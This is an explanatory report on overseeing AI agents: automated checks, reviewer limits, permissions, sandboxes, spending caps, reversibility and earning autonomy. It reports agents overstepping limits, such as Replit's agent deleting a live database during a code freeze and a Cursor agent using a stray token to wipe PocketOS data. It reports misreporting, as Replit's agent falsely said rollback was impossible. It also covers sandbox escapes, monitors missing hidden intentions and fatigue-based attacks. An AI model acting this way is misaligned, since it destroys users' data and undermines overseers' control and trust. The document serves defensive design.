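A plan can't cover decisions an agent makes later, such as Mythos 5's decision in the middle of a run to publish a malicious package. It therefore makes sense for a person to approve the plan and for an automated check to compare later actions with it, referring any proposed departure to the person. A plan that names the exact branches to delete would also remove much of the ambiguity that caused auto mode to fail in Ji and colleagues' test. I don't know of an experiment that has measured this combination.

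Bengio and colleagues' alternatives to approving every action include reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions, and letting people redirect an agent mid-task. Experienced Claude Code users already do more redirecting than newer users, since they interrupt the agent more often.

Some companies that use auto mode still keep certain decisions for people. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article that Anthropic published, interviews several of their staff:

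- An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his programming, but reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.
- An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure.
- A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

These are satisfied customers whom Anthropic selected, but their exceptions are sensible because the requests are relatively few, a mistake would do serious damage, and the reviewer knows the system or the recipient. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with its own study, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, because those testers had nothing at stake and many prompts to get through. These studies don't measure how much better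 people do under favourable conditions.

People can also find problems afterwards that an automated check has missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an agent that takes customers' orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. People read all the test conversations, and the system's built-in AI judge had caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems they confirmed. The judge assessed service quality rather than dangerous actions, so the figure isn't comparable with those for auto mode. Its criteria covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalisation, so it could easily miss other problems. Reading everything is too slow for most operators, and it happens too late to prevent irreversible actions.

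### When agent and checker share a blind spot

If one model checks another, the risk depends on how often both are wrong about the same thing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

chance that both are wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)]

| Error rate of each model | Correlation | Chance that both are wrong |
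|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

The two correlations in the table come from the same study, in which pairs of open models judged whether statements were true. When the study read these judgements from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method it was slightly higher. The table suggests that halving both error rates helps far more than choosing a checker from another family. Judging fixed statements is simpler than judging an agent's actions, so these numbers may not apply to checks on agents.

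Anthropic originally ran auto mode's classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a Claude model was checking other Claude models. Withholding the agent's explanations prevents a mistaken argument in them from affecting the classifier's decision. But both models can still misread the user's request in the same way. The classifier then approves the action, and the log looks the same as when both are right.

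Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because its requests may look harmless or it may do the damage inside the sandbox. They recommend adding other kinds of monitoring, including checks of the model's written reasoning. Anthropic points out that a classifier that ignores the reasoning can still catch a harmful action when the reasoning looks innocent.

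### Who checks the checker

An operator can easily count the actions a check blocks, but the actions it should have blocked are mixed in with the rest of its approvals. If these misses are rare, a small random sample of approvals will usually contain none of them.

Planted tests are much more efficient. With 100 planted dangerous actions, an operator could measure a catch rate of 89% to within about six percentage points. The result covers only the kinds of danger the tester thought of, which is a good reason to have outsiders such as Apollo or Ji and colleagues write some of the tests. OpenAI also tracks how often users override Auto-review, and its testers found cases where it could be misled into approving a command.

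Human reviewers can be tested the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. It also recommends moving reviewers between tasks before they tire, and not letting anyone who benefits from an approval give it. Companies rarely meet that last standard with their automated checks. Anthropic and OpenAI each build both the agent and the check, and they produced or commissioned most of the favourable results above.

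Any such test also requires agreement on which actions are dangerous. Turan had a model label 125 actions three times, playing a different reviewer each time. It labeled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but an operator can't tell what the check has missed without first deciding which reviewer is right.

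## Limiting and undoing the damage an agent can do

Some safeguards work even if nobody recognises an action as wrong. A $100 limit on refunds stops a $5,000 refund, whatever led the agent to approve it. But because the limit depends only on the amount, it also stops a $5,000 refund that the shop owes.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

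Lemkin had declared a code freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without his permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could still change both code and data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's posts from the following days. On 20 July, he wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

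The agent could reach live data because the app used one database for both testing and real users, which SaaStr had not realised. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

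| Safeguard | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Separate live database that the agent can't change | Prevents the loss |
| Code freeze that withdraws the agent's write access | Prevents the loss |
| Cap on deletions | Saves most records, if it also covers deleting whole tables |
| Delayed deletion | Lets Lemkin cancel the deletion once he notices it |
| Stop button | Too late, because Lemkin found out afterwards |
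| Independent log | Shows at once what is missing and which versions remain |
| Rollback | Restores the data, and would have done so sooner if Lemkin had known it worked |

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

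Under Replit's current rules, the agent can't modify the live database and reads only a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the test database, such as removing a column, still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval. It also keeps a removed database for seven days. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that an ordinary rollback doesn't restore the database unless the user selects it, and that restoring the live database is a separate procedure. Someone in a hurry could restore the code and wrongly assume that the data had been restored too.

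### Permissions that fit the task and then expire

Separating the databases is an example of least privilege. Companies usually assign permissions by role, because reissuing an employee's access for every task would take too long. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents don't need this compromise, since their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The agent then never receives credentials for anything else, so it can't misuse them even if it is highly capable or deceptive.

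An agent may find a credential other than the one it was given. In April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed live data to be deleted, and the agent deleted the production database in nine seconds.

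Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to a single project or environment existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. If the token had expired when the work on web addresses was finished, the agent could not have used it, whatever its scope.

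Agents also can't be relied on to choose the narrower of two tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models picked a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time. Removing or restricting the broader tool is safer. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls restricting a tool "tool fencing". The tool itself rejects forbidden targets or values, so the limit holds even if the model ignores its instructions.

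Tight permissions slow work down and sometimes block legitimate tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. It also warns that software may misjudge what a task requires, and that a manipulated request can include excessive permissions. Reviewing permissions one at a time misses some dangers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it.

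### Sandboxes for files and network

A sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, because an agent can use a gap in one to get around the other. If the network is open, the agent can send out any file it can read, and if file access is unrestricted, it may find a stored key or change the settings that restrict the network. The PocketOS agent needed both a file unrelated to its task and a connection to Railway, so blocking either would have saved the database.

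Many tasks need some outside access, if only to download software, which makes it hard to isolate an agent completely, and every exception is a possible way out. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex agents start with network access off and can edit files only in their current workspace.

Sandboxes fail when someone misconfigures them or when the agent finds a flaw in them. Both happened in the incidents disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic then searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

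Even a perfect sandbox doesn't prevent an agent from doing damage with the tools it is supposed to use. For example, an agent that has no access to files or the internet, and whose only tool issues refunds, can still refund every customer by mistake.

### Caps and delays for a refund agent

Suppose a shop's agent decides 5,000 refund requests a day. It normally approves 1,500 of them at an average of $40, or $60,000 a day. The payment system accepts refunds of up to $1,000. In the worst case, the agent pays the maximum on every request and no customer deserves it. Staff discover this after 48 hours and stop all payments.

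The shop could add a cap of $100 per refund, a cap of $100,000 over any 24 hours, or a 24-hour delay before the money leaves:

worst loss = most the agent can approve per day × (days until discovery − days of delay)

| Caps | Worst loss without delay | Worst loss with 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $5 million |
| $100 per refund | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $100,000 per day | $200,000 | $100,000 |
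| Both | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The cap per refund gives people more time to catch bad refunds before they use up the daily cap. At $1,000 each, 100 bad refunds use up the daily cap in about half an hour, and honest customers get no refunds for the rest of the day. At $100 each, this takes nearly five hours.

A cap is also more useful if someone gets an alert when the agent reaches it. Staff who responded within the day could cancel every delayed payment and prevent any loss. Without an alert, the delay prevents only one day's losses, however long the fault lasts. If staff took 30 days to discover the fault, the delay would reduce the worst loss under the daily cap only from $3 million to $2.9 million.

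A cap can allow larger losses than intended, depending on when it resets and whether copies of the agent share it. If the daily cap resets at midnight, a 48-hour fault that starts at noon spans three calendar days and can cost $300,000. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and each has its own cap, the possible loss is ten times as large. The payment system should therefore count all refunds together over a rolling period.

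Caps also do little about modest errors. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 500 extra $40 refunds a day. Total refunds rise to $80,000 a day, which is still under the cap, and the shop loses $20,000 a day. After 60 days it has lost $1.2 million, six times the worst case for a two-day fault under the daily cap. The shop would catch this only by checking a sample of refunds or noticing that the total had risen by a third.

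The limits also have drawbacks on every normal day. If 4% of deserved refunds exceed $100, staff have to handle 60 a day by hand. The daily cap will probably be too low after Christmas, and the delay makes every honest customer wait.

### Drafts, waiting periods and backups

A delay is one way to make an action reversible for a while. Safin and Balta describe another, write staging, in which the agent changes a draft and the official record stays the same until someone confirms the draft. This adds time, and if the system doesn't support drafts, the operator has to build a separate layer for them. They also point out that approving an action doesn't make it easier to reverse; a payment is as hard to recover with a manager's signature as without one.

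A waiting period works only if it covers every way to take the action. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the PocketOS agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the interface now waits 48 hours as well.

A waiting period before deletion can confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user, meirelon, saw that deleted volumes were still listed, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command. The waiting period also keeps data that a company may want to erase quickly.

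Backups allow recovery after the waiting period ends, but restoring one can also erase good work done since the error, and the longer the error goes unnoticed, the more work is lost. In experiments reported in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), restoring a saved copy of a whole file reversed the agent's edit but also erased changes that someone else had made since. Merging the two versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes unresolved.

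### Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it did

An operator needs to be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. A stop command sent to the agent as a message works only if the agent follows it, and the agent may be able to switch off a stop program that runs under its own account. Bengio and colleagues recommend controls that run outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't alter. They also recommend intermediate steps before a full shutdown, such as slowing the agent down, pausing it or cutting it off from some systems.

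Stopping an agent abruptly can leave a task half done, such as when it has cancelled an order but not refunded it. Scheduled jobs will still run after the agent's process ends, and other agents may carry on with work it gave them. The operator therefore also has to withdraw credentials and cancel pending work.

Stopping an agent completely only prevents further actions, so stopping the refund agent after two days prevents a third day of losses but doesn't recover the $10 million. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

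| Action | Full record? | Can the operator restore it alone? | No outsider involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a private file with a saved copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion of a live database with a backup | Up to the last backup | Yes | Not if customers needed it meanwhile |
| Refund already paid | Yes | No, the customer has the money | No |
| Customer list emailed to a stranger | Yes | No, the stranger has a copy | No |

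When exact restoration is impossible, the operator may still be able to compensate, for instance by charging the customer again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this idea to database research from the 1980s. Compensation often leaves some of the harm in place. When people arrived to collect cars on a Saturday morning, PocketOS's customers had no record of the bookings, and recovering the database later did not undo that disruption.

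Disclosure is the hardest kind of damage to undo because people can't be made to forget what they have read. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't change a patient's medical history. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state of a system before every destructive action. It acknowledges that this doesn't cover sent emails or published messages, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the operator's systems. Protecting private data depends almost entirely on limiting what the agent can read and where it can send information.

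Many of the tools that agents can use have irreversible effects. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools by the broadest effect each could have. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible of five classes. These ratings are drafts and don't measure how often agents use each tool. They are also uncertain. When one of the authors reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a less reversible class. An operator who is unsure whether an action can be undone should probably assume that it can't.

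### Logs that identify the agent and the authoriser

Logs can help people discover damage sooner and see what needs repair, though they don't prevent it by themselves. Bengio and colleagues want records to establish which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. If an agent works under an employee's account, the log shows only the employee. Railway's system treated the PocketOS agent's request exactly like one from an ordinary deployment script. If agents had their own credentials, a service could also apply stricter rules to them, such as a longer wait before deletion.

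An agent's later explanation is no substitute for a log. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model asked to explain itself produces plausible text that may not describe what caused the action. The false claim about rollback shows that relying on such text during an emergency can be harmful.

Logs fail when nobody reads them, as with the Philadelphia tip, or when the agent can edit them. They can also contain customers' data, which makes them a target. Most record too little to repair the damage. The operator needs to know which later decisions relied on a faulty record, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to trace and reverse such decisions was rare, and the ability to reverse effects outside the agent's own system even rarer.

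### Several layers with one weakness

In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the tests behind its July disclosure had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It said they should also have had explicit limits in the prompt, a procedure for checking that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run. The company had already protected its own systems, for example by blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. But it had largely overlooked tests run by other companies.

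Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and, when it finds one, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to check the sandbox before every evaluation, and to have the model try to break out beforehand under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Extra layers of protection help much less if one cause can defeat several of them. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt and the sandbox both depended on the mistaken belief that the internet was out of reach, so they failed together. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, although a model can disobey it.

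PocketOS also nominally had several layers of protection: a separate test environment, written rules against destructive commands, and backups. But one token gave access to the live environment from the test environment, and the live data and its backups were on the same volume, so a single deletion removed both. The latest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data, presumably from the disaster recovery copies it keeps at another site.

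Operators can look for such weaknesses by listing what each layer depends on: which account controls it, who configured it, where it is stored and which model runs it. If the same entry appears under every layer, the operator has fewer independent layers than it seems.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

The usual objection to limits is that they leave an agent with little autonomy and that annoyed users will turn them off. Usage data partly support this objection. Many Claude Code users turn off permission checks, and experienced users are more likely than new ones to approve everything automatically. Convenience also led to the overly broad token at PocketOS.

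However, those users are avoiding prompts that interrupt them, and a sandbox or daily cap doesn't interrupt them until the agent reaches it. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own agents, most actions needed no approval because they stayed inside the sandbox, so the sandbox gave the agents more freedom to work alone. Safin and Balta likewise argue that the less an agent can damage, the less supervision it needs. No public data seem to show how often operators remove sandboxes or raise caps, which would test the objection more directly.

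The objection is strongest when an agent can't finish its task within the limits. The user then has a good reason to grant broad access, and the agent may try to get around the limits, as Mythos 5 often did in simulations that had no legitimate solution. A quick way to request extra access that expires after the task would help with both problems.

A well-chosen limit can also add very little work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under a rule that, once an agent had read data, required approval for any action that could send information to a destination not on an approved list. In 1,209 harmless runs, this rule required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule that required approval for every action that changes something. In the 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a specific action, the new rule would have paused the harmful action every time, while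 the simpler rule would have paused it in 18. The other 11 were caught because the new rule treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The runs came from one older model, and a replay can't show whether a person would have refused the request.

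## How much oversight each kind of use needs

Reviewing every action wastes people's time if an agent can do little damage, and it isn't enough protection if one missed error could ruin a company. Researchers have proposed several scales for sorting agents by the supervision they need. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, these scales rank agents by the tasks they can perform, their role, or the role left to the user.

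### Three scales

The user's role is the basis of the scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, so a very capable agent can still have little autonomy. To illustrate this, they take one agent with fixed tools and one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and vary only what the user does:

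- An operator does the research and calls on the agent for help, such as suggested search terms.
- A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- A consultant comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but can't edit the work directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
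- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

An unattended run can fall under any of the last three roles, depending on when the agent stops to ask.

Safin and Balta adopt these roles and add a separate scale for the reach of an agent's actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, from the oil company ExxonMobil. The company first rates what a system can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy it will consider. It then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

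Each column in the table is a separate scale, so an agent can be at level 5 in one and level 3 in another.

| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Reach of actions (Safin and Balta) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Works only with material it is given | Does a single task when called |
| 2 | Collaborator | Uses safe local tools | Gives advice but takes no action |
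| 3 | Consultant | Reads outside sources | Acts under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse or limit harm |
| 4 | Approver | Makes changes that are cheap to undo | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Observer | Makes changes that are costly to undo | Makes its own decisions within set policies |

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil gives one level less autonomy than they are capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work alone, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential repairs. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source and an engineer can't correct the size of a piece of equipment once it is down a well. These examples show how a company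 can apply the scale, but the paper gives no error rates for either system to show whether ExxonMobil chose the right levels.

### Why a single ladder misleads

Two of Safin and Balta's examples show why the user's role isn't enough to determine how much oversight an agent needs. In one, an agent continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, with nobody approving its steps. In the other, an official triggers every step, but the agent can make changes that are hard to reverse. The first agent looks much more dangerous if the two are ranked by autonomy alone.

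Suppose the first agent writes 100 summaries a night, 5% of them are wrong, and each wrong summary wastes $20 of staff time. The expected loss is $100 a night. Now suppose a supervised agent deletes one old database a day and picks the wrong one 1% of the time. If its reviewer catches 80% of these errors and each missed error costs $200,000, the expected loss is $400 a day. That is four times the loss from the summaries, even though the supervised agent takes only one action a day. Its worst possible daily loss is $200,000, compared with $2,000 if every summary were wrong.

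The overnight agent is safer only if it can't leak anything. If it could also read customer records and open any web page, an attacker could use a prompt injection to make the agent send out those records. On Safin and Balta's scale, it would still count as a read-only agent at level 3, although a leak can be harder to undo than a payment.

More detailed scoring can catch this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people a failure could affect. A single high score puts an agent in the top risk tier, whatever its other scores. But operating without real-time oversight also counts as a high score, so the harmless legislation agent could end up in the same tier as the one that deletes databases. The tier is a useful warning, but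 an operator with one reviewer and two agents still has to decide which agent the reviewer should oversee.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, c the chance that a reviewer catches the error, L the loss that catching it would avoid, and k the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the expected cost is p × (1 − c) × L + k. The review pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

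chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × avoidable loss > cost of review

The avoidable loss excludes anything the operator could recover anyway, for instance from a backup. The burden of review includes the reviewer's time, the delay and any good actions the reviewer wrongly refuses. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, develops a similar rule for sending uncertain documents to a person, and also assumes that review takes resources and reviewers can make mistakes.

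*Act or Escalate?* (2026) covers the simpler case where the human is always right. In that case, an agent should hand a decision to the human whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the human's work divided by the cost of an error. If the work costs $1 and an error costs $50, the agent should hand over any decision it has more than a 2% chance of getting wrong. This requires the agent to know how often it is wrong, and the paper proves that expected costs rise as the agent's estimate becomes more biased in either direction.

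The table applies the full rule to two invented cases. The fresh reviewer catches 80% of errors and the tired one 20%.

| | $40 refund | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 2% | 1% |
| Avoidable loss | $40 | $200,000 |
| Cost of review | $1 | $30 |
| Expected saving with a fresh reviewer | $0.64 | $1,600 |
| Expected saving with a tired reviewer | $0.16 | $400 |

Reviewing the refund costs more than it saves, even when the reviewer is fresh. At these rates, a review saves money only on refunds above $62.50, or above $250 if the reviewer is tired. A shop could let the agent issue smaller refunds without review and check a sample of them later.

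Reviewing the deletion is worth the cost in both cases, but a tired review still leaves an expected loss of $1,600 per deletion. A tested backup that reduced the possible loss from $200,000 to $2,000 would cut the expected loss to $20 without any review. A fresh reviewer would then save only another $16, less than the $30 cost of the review. The operator should therefore reduce the possible loss first, then calculate whether a review is still worthwhile.

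### The hidden cost of one more request

Each request takes up a reviewer's time and leaves less attention for the requests that follow. In Turan's simulation, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with every request after the 25th, down to a minimum of 20%. If a database deletion is waiting further back in the queue, adding a refund ahead of it lowers the chance of catching a wrong deletion by two points. That raises the expected loss by $40 (0.02 × 1% × $200,000), while checking the refund saves only 64 cents. Refunds and deletions should therefore go to different reviewers, or refunds should skip human review.

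An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a cautious filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker needed 50 harmless actions to get a malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the filter sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. The exact numbers depend on Turan's assumptions about fatigue, but an operator can still apply the lesson by limiting how many requests each reviewer receives.

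### Errors that spread

The rule treats each action separately, although an early mistake can spoil many later actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. Without this effect, the cheapest policy is to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise.

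When the model includes this effect, reviewing only some actions can be best. If the harm per action starts at about a third of the cost of review, the best share to review is roughly a fifth. If it starts at 80% of the cost, the best share is 92%. These shares depend on an assumed rate of spread, and the model ignores errors that reviewers miss.

The model also doesn't cover which actions to review. Under the review rule, the best ones to review are decisions that many later steps depend on, such as who counts as a former customer, because the avoidable loss includes the damage from every step that follows.

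### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a figure for the avoidable loss, and for some actions there is no sensible one. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its calculation would assign the same loss to a chemical leak that bankrupts it and to one that also kills a thousand people. Averages are also a poor guide to irrecoverable losses, since a bankrupt company can't benefit from later good luck. For such actions, the operator should restrict permissions so that no single approval, however careless, can cause a disaster.

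A second problem is that the person who pays for the review may not bear the loss. The false tip that Anthropic's model submitted to the Philadelphia police had almost no direct cost for Anthropic, so even a $1 review would have looked wasteful if only that cost counted. A detective who followed the tip, or a relative of the victim who heard about it, would have thought the review worthwhile. The rule still works if the avoidable loss includes everyone's losses, but an operator has little incentive to count other people's losses unless a law or contract requires it.

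The error rate is often unknown too. In the deletion example, a fresh review is worthwhile unless the agent's error rate is below about one in 5,300. An operator who can't show that the agent is that reliable should keep the reviewer. The question is easier to settle for refunds, where review is worthwhile only if more than about 3% are wrong. Checking a few hundred past refunds would usually be enough.

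### Seven kinds of use

The table lists a suggested starting point for each kind of use. The entries are judgements based on the review rule and the evidence on permissions, prompt injection and reviewers. An agent that does several kinds of work needs the oversight in every row that applies to it.

| Use | What to review | Who reviews | When | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The whole draft | The person who will use it | Before use | No ability to send or submit |
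| Read-only analysis | A sample, plus anything behind a major decision | Someone who knows the subject | Before anyone relies on it | No write access, and no private data if it can reach the open web |
| Reversible changes, such as code on a separate branch | The plan and the finished result | The owner of the code or records | Before work starts and before release | Sandbox, saved versions, automated check on each risky action |
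| Small routine transactions, such as refunds | Unusual cases and a random sample | Trained staff, with someone else checking the sample | Unusual cases before payment, the sample every day | Caps per transaction and per day, delayed payment, alerts |
| Messages to outsiders | Each message, or the template and recipient list for a bulk mailing | The person responsible for the relationship | Before sending | Approved recipients, a limit on volume, access only to relevant data |
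| Irreversible or very costly actions | Each action and its likely effects | A named expert with few other requests | Immediately before the action | Credentials that expire, tested backups, a waiting period where possible |
| Groups of agents | The overall plan, transfers of access and combined results | One person responsible for the whole group | Before the start, when access widens and during the run | Shared caps, traceable authorisation, one stop control for all agents |

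A person should normally review every draft, every individual message to an outsider and every irreversible or very costly action. Even for drafts, the system's inability to send them matters as much as the person's review. For other uses, the person reviews a sample, selected decisions or the finished result, and limits on what the system can do restrict the damage from errors in the rest.

Safin and Balta describe a public body that moved from full review to review of selected cases. Its agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. At first, an expert confirmed every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the organisation sent the expert only the cases where the system's confidence was low. This was reasonable because the recipients could notice a misdirected document and pass it on. The same arrangement would be riskier for letters to the public,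 because disclosing someone's medical file to a stranger can't be undone.

Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the risk tier of its riskiest member, because one risky agent can spread its effects through the others. *Soei* (2026) proposes autonomy levels for programming agents and requires a record of where each piece of work came from before agents may build on one another's results. With that record, the operator can find the work that relied on an agent's mistake.

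### Making sure someone can do the reviewing

The oversight described in each row of the table is only useful if a specific person has the time and authority to carry it out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming an owner for each decision, and giving that person the power to stop or change an action before making them accountable for it. An owner without that power would be blamed for damage they could not prevent.

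It also recommends converting an automated check's percentages into numbers of cases, since a small percentage can still mean a lot of review. If agents take 40,000 actions a day, a check that flags 0.5% of them produces 200 cases a day, which take ten hours to review at three minutes each.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum sustainable workload for reviewers at each level of risk. If requests exceed it, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing agents down is unpopular because people often use them for their speed. But if requests keep arriving faster than reviewers can read them, the operator no longer has the oversight it planned.

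### How an agent can earn autonomy

An operator may want to remove a review once an agent has a good record. The rarer the failure the operator needs to rule out, the better that record has to be.

If an agent fails at a rate of ε, the chance that n independent cases are all clean is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the highest failure rate compatible with n clean cases at 95% confidence. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

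| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | About 30,000 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticises letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, because ten clean cases can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. The agent's actual failure rate is probably lower, but ten cases are too few to show that.

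The two researchers work at Pheo, a company that makes software for controlling agents' actions. Their system resets the count to zero after every rejection, which gives a poor agent as many attempts as it needs. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would need 67 cases on average to get ten clean ones in a row. It is safer to fix the number of cases in advance and count every failure. One failure raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

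A missed error also looks like a clean case. If reviewers catch a share c of failures, the bound becomes:

highest failure rate = 3 / (c × n)

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 37,500 cases with no reported failures if the reviewer catches 80% of failures, and 150,000 if the reviewer catches only 20%. An operator who assumes that an inattentive reviewer of the second kind catches every failure may believe an agent is five times as reliable as the evidence shows.

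Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, recognise this problem and also recommend testing reviewers with planted errors. In their scheme, agents earn autonomy separately for each skill. Promotion requires a low and falling rate of corrections and a person's decision, while demotion is automatic when quality declines. This asymmetry makes sense because a needless demotion usually wastes some time, while a premature promotion can cause lasting damage. However, their small pilot measured the quality of a model's answers, not whether the promotion rules select safe agents.

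The cases also have to resemble the work the agent will do alone. Thirty thousand refunds for undamaged shoes are weak evidence of how well it will handle disputed refunds for plane tickets. Even at one error in 10,000, an agent that decides 5,000 refunds a day would make an error every two days on average.

### Why the count has to restart

The record applies to a particular combination of model, tools and surroundings. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent, and that the certificate lapse when the model, tools or surroundings change. The developer could renew it more quickly after a minor update. *Soei* would demote an agent automatically if, for example, a new model made more unverified claims in repeated tests.

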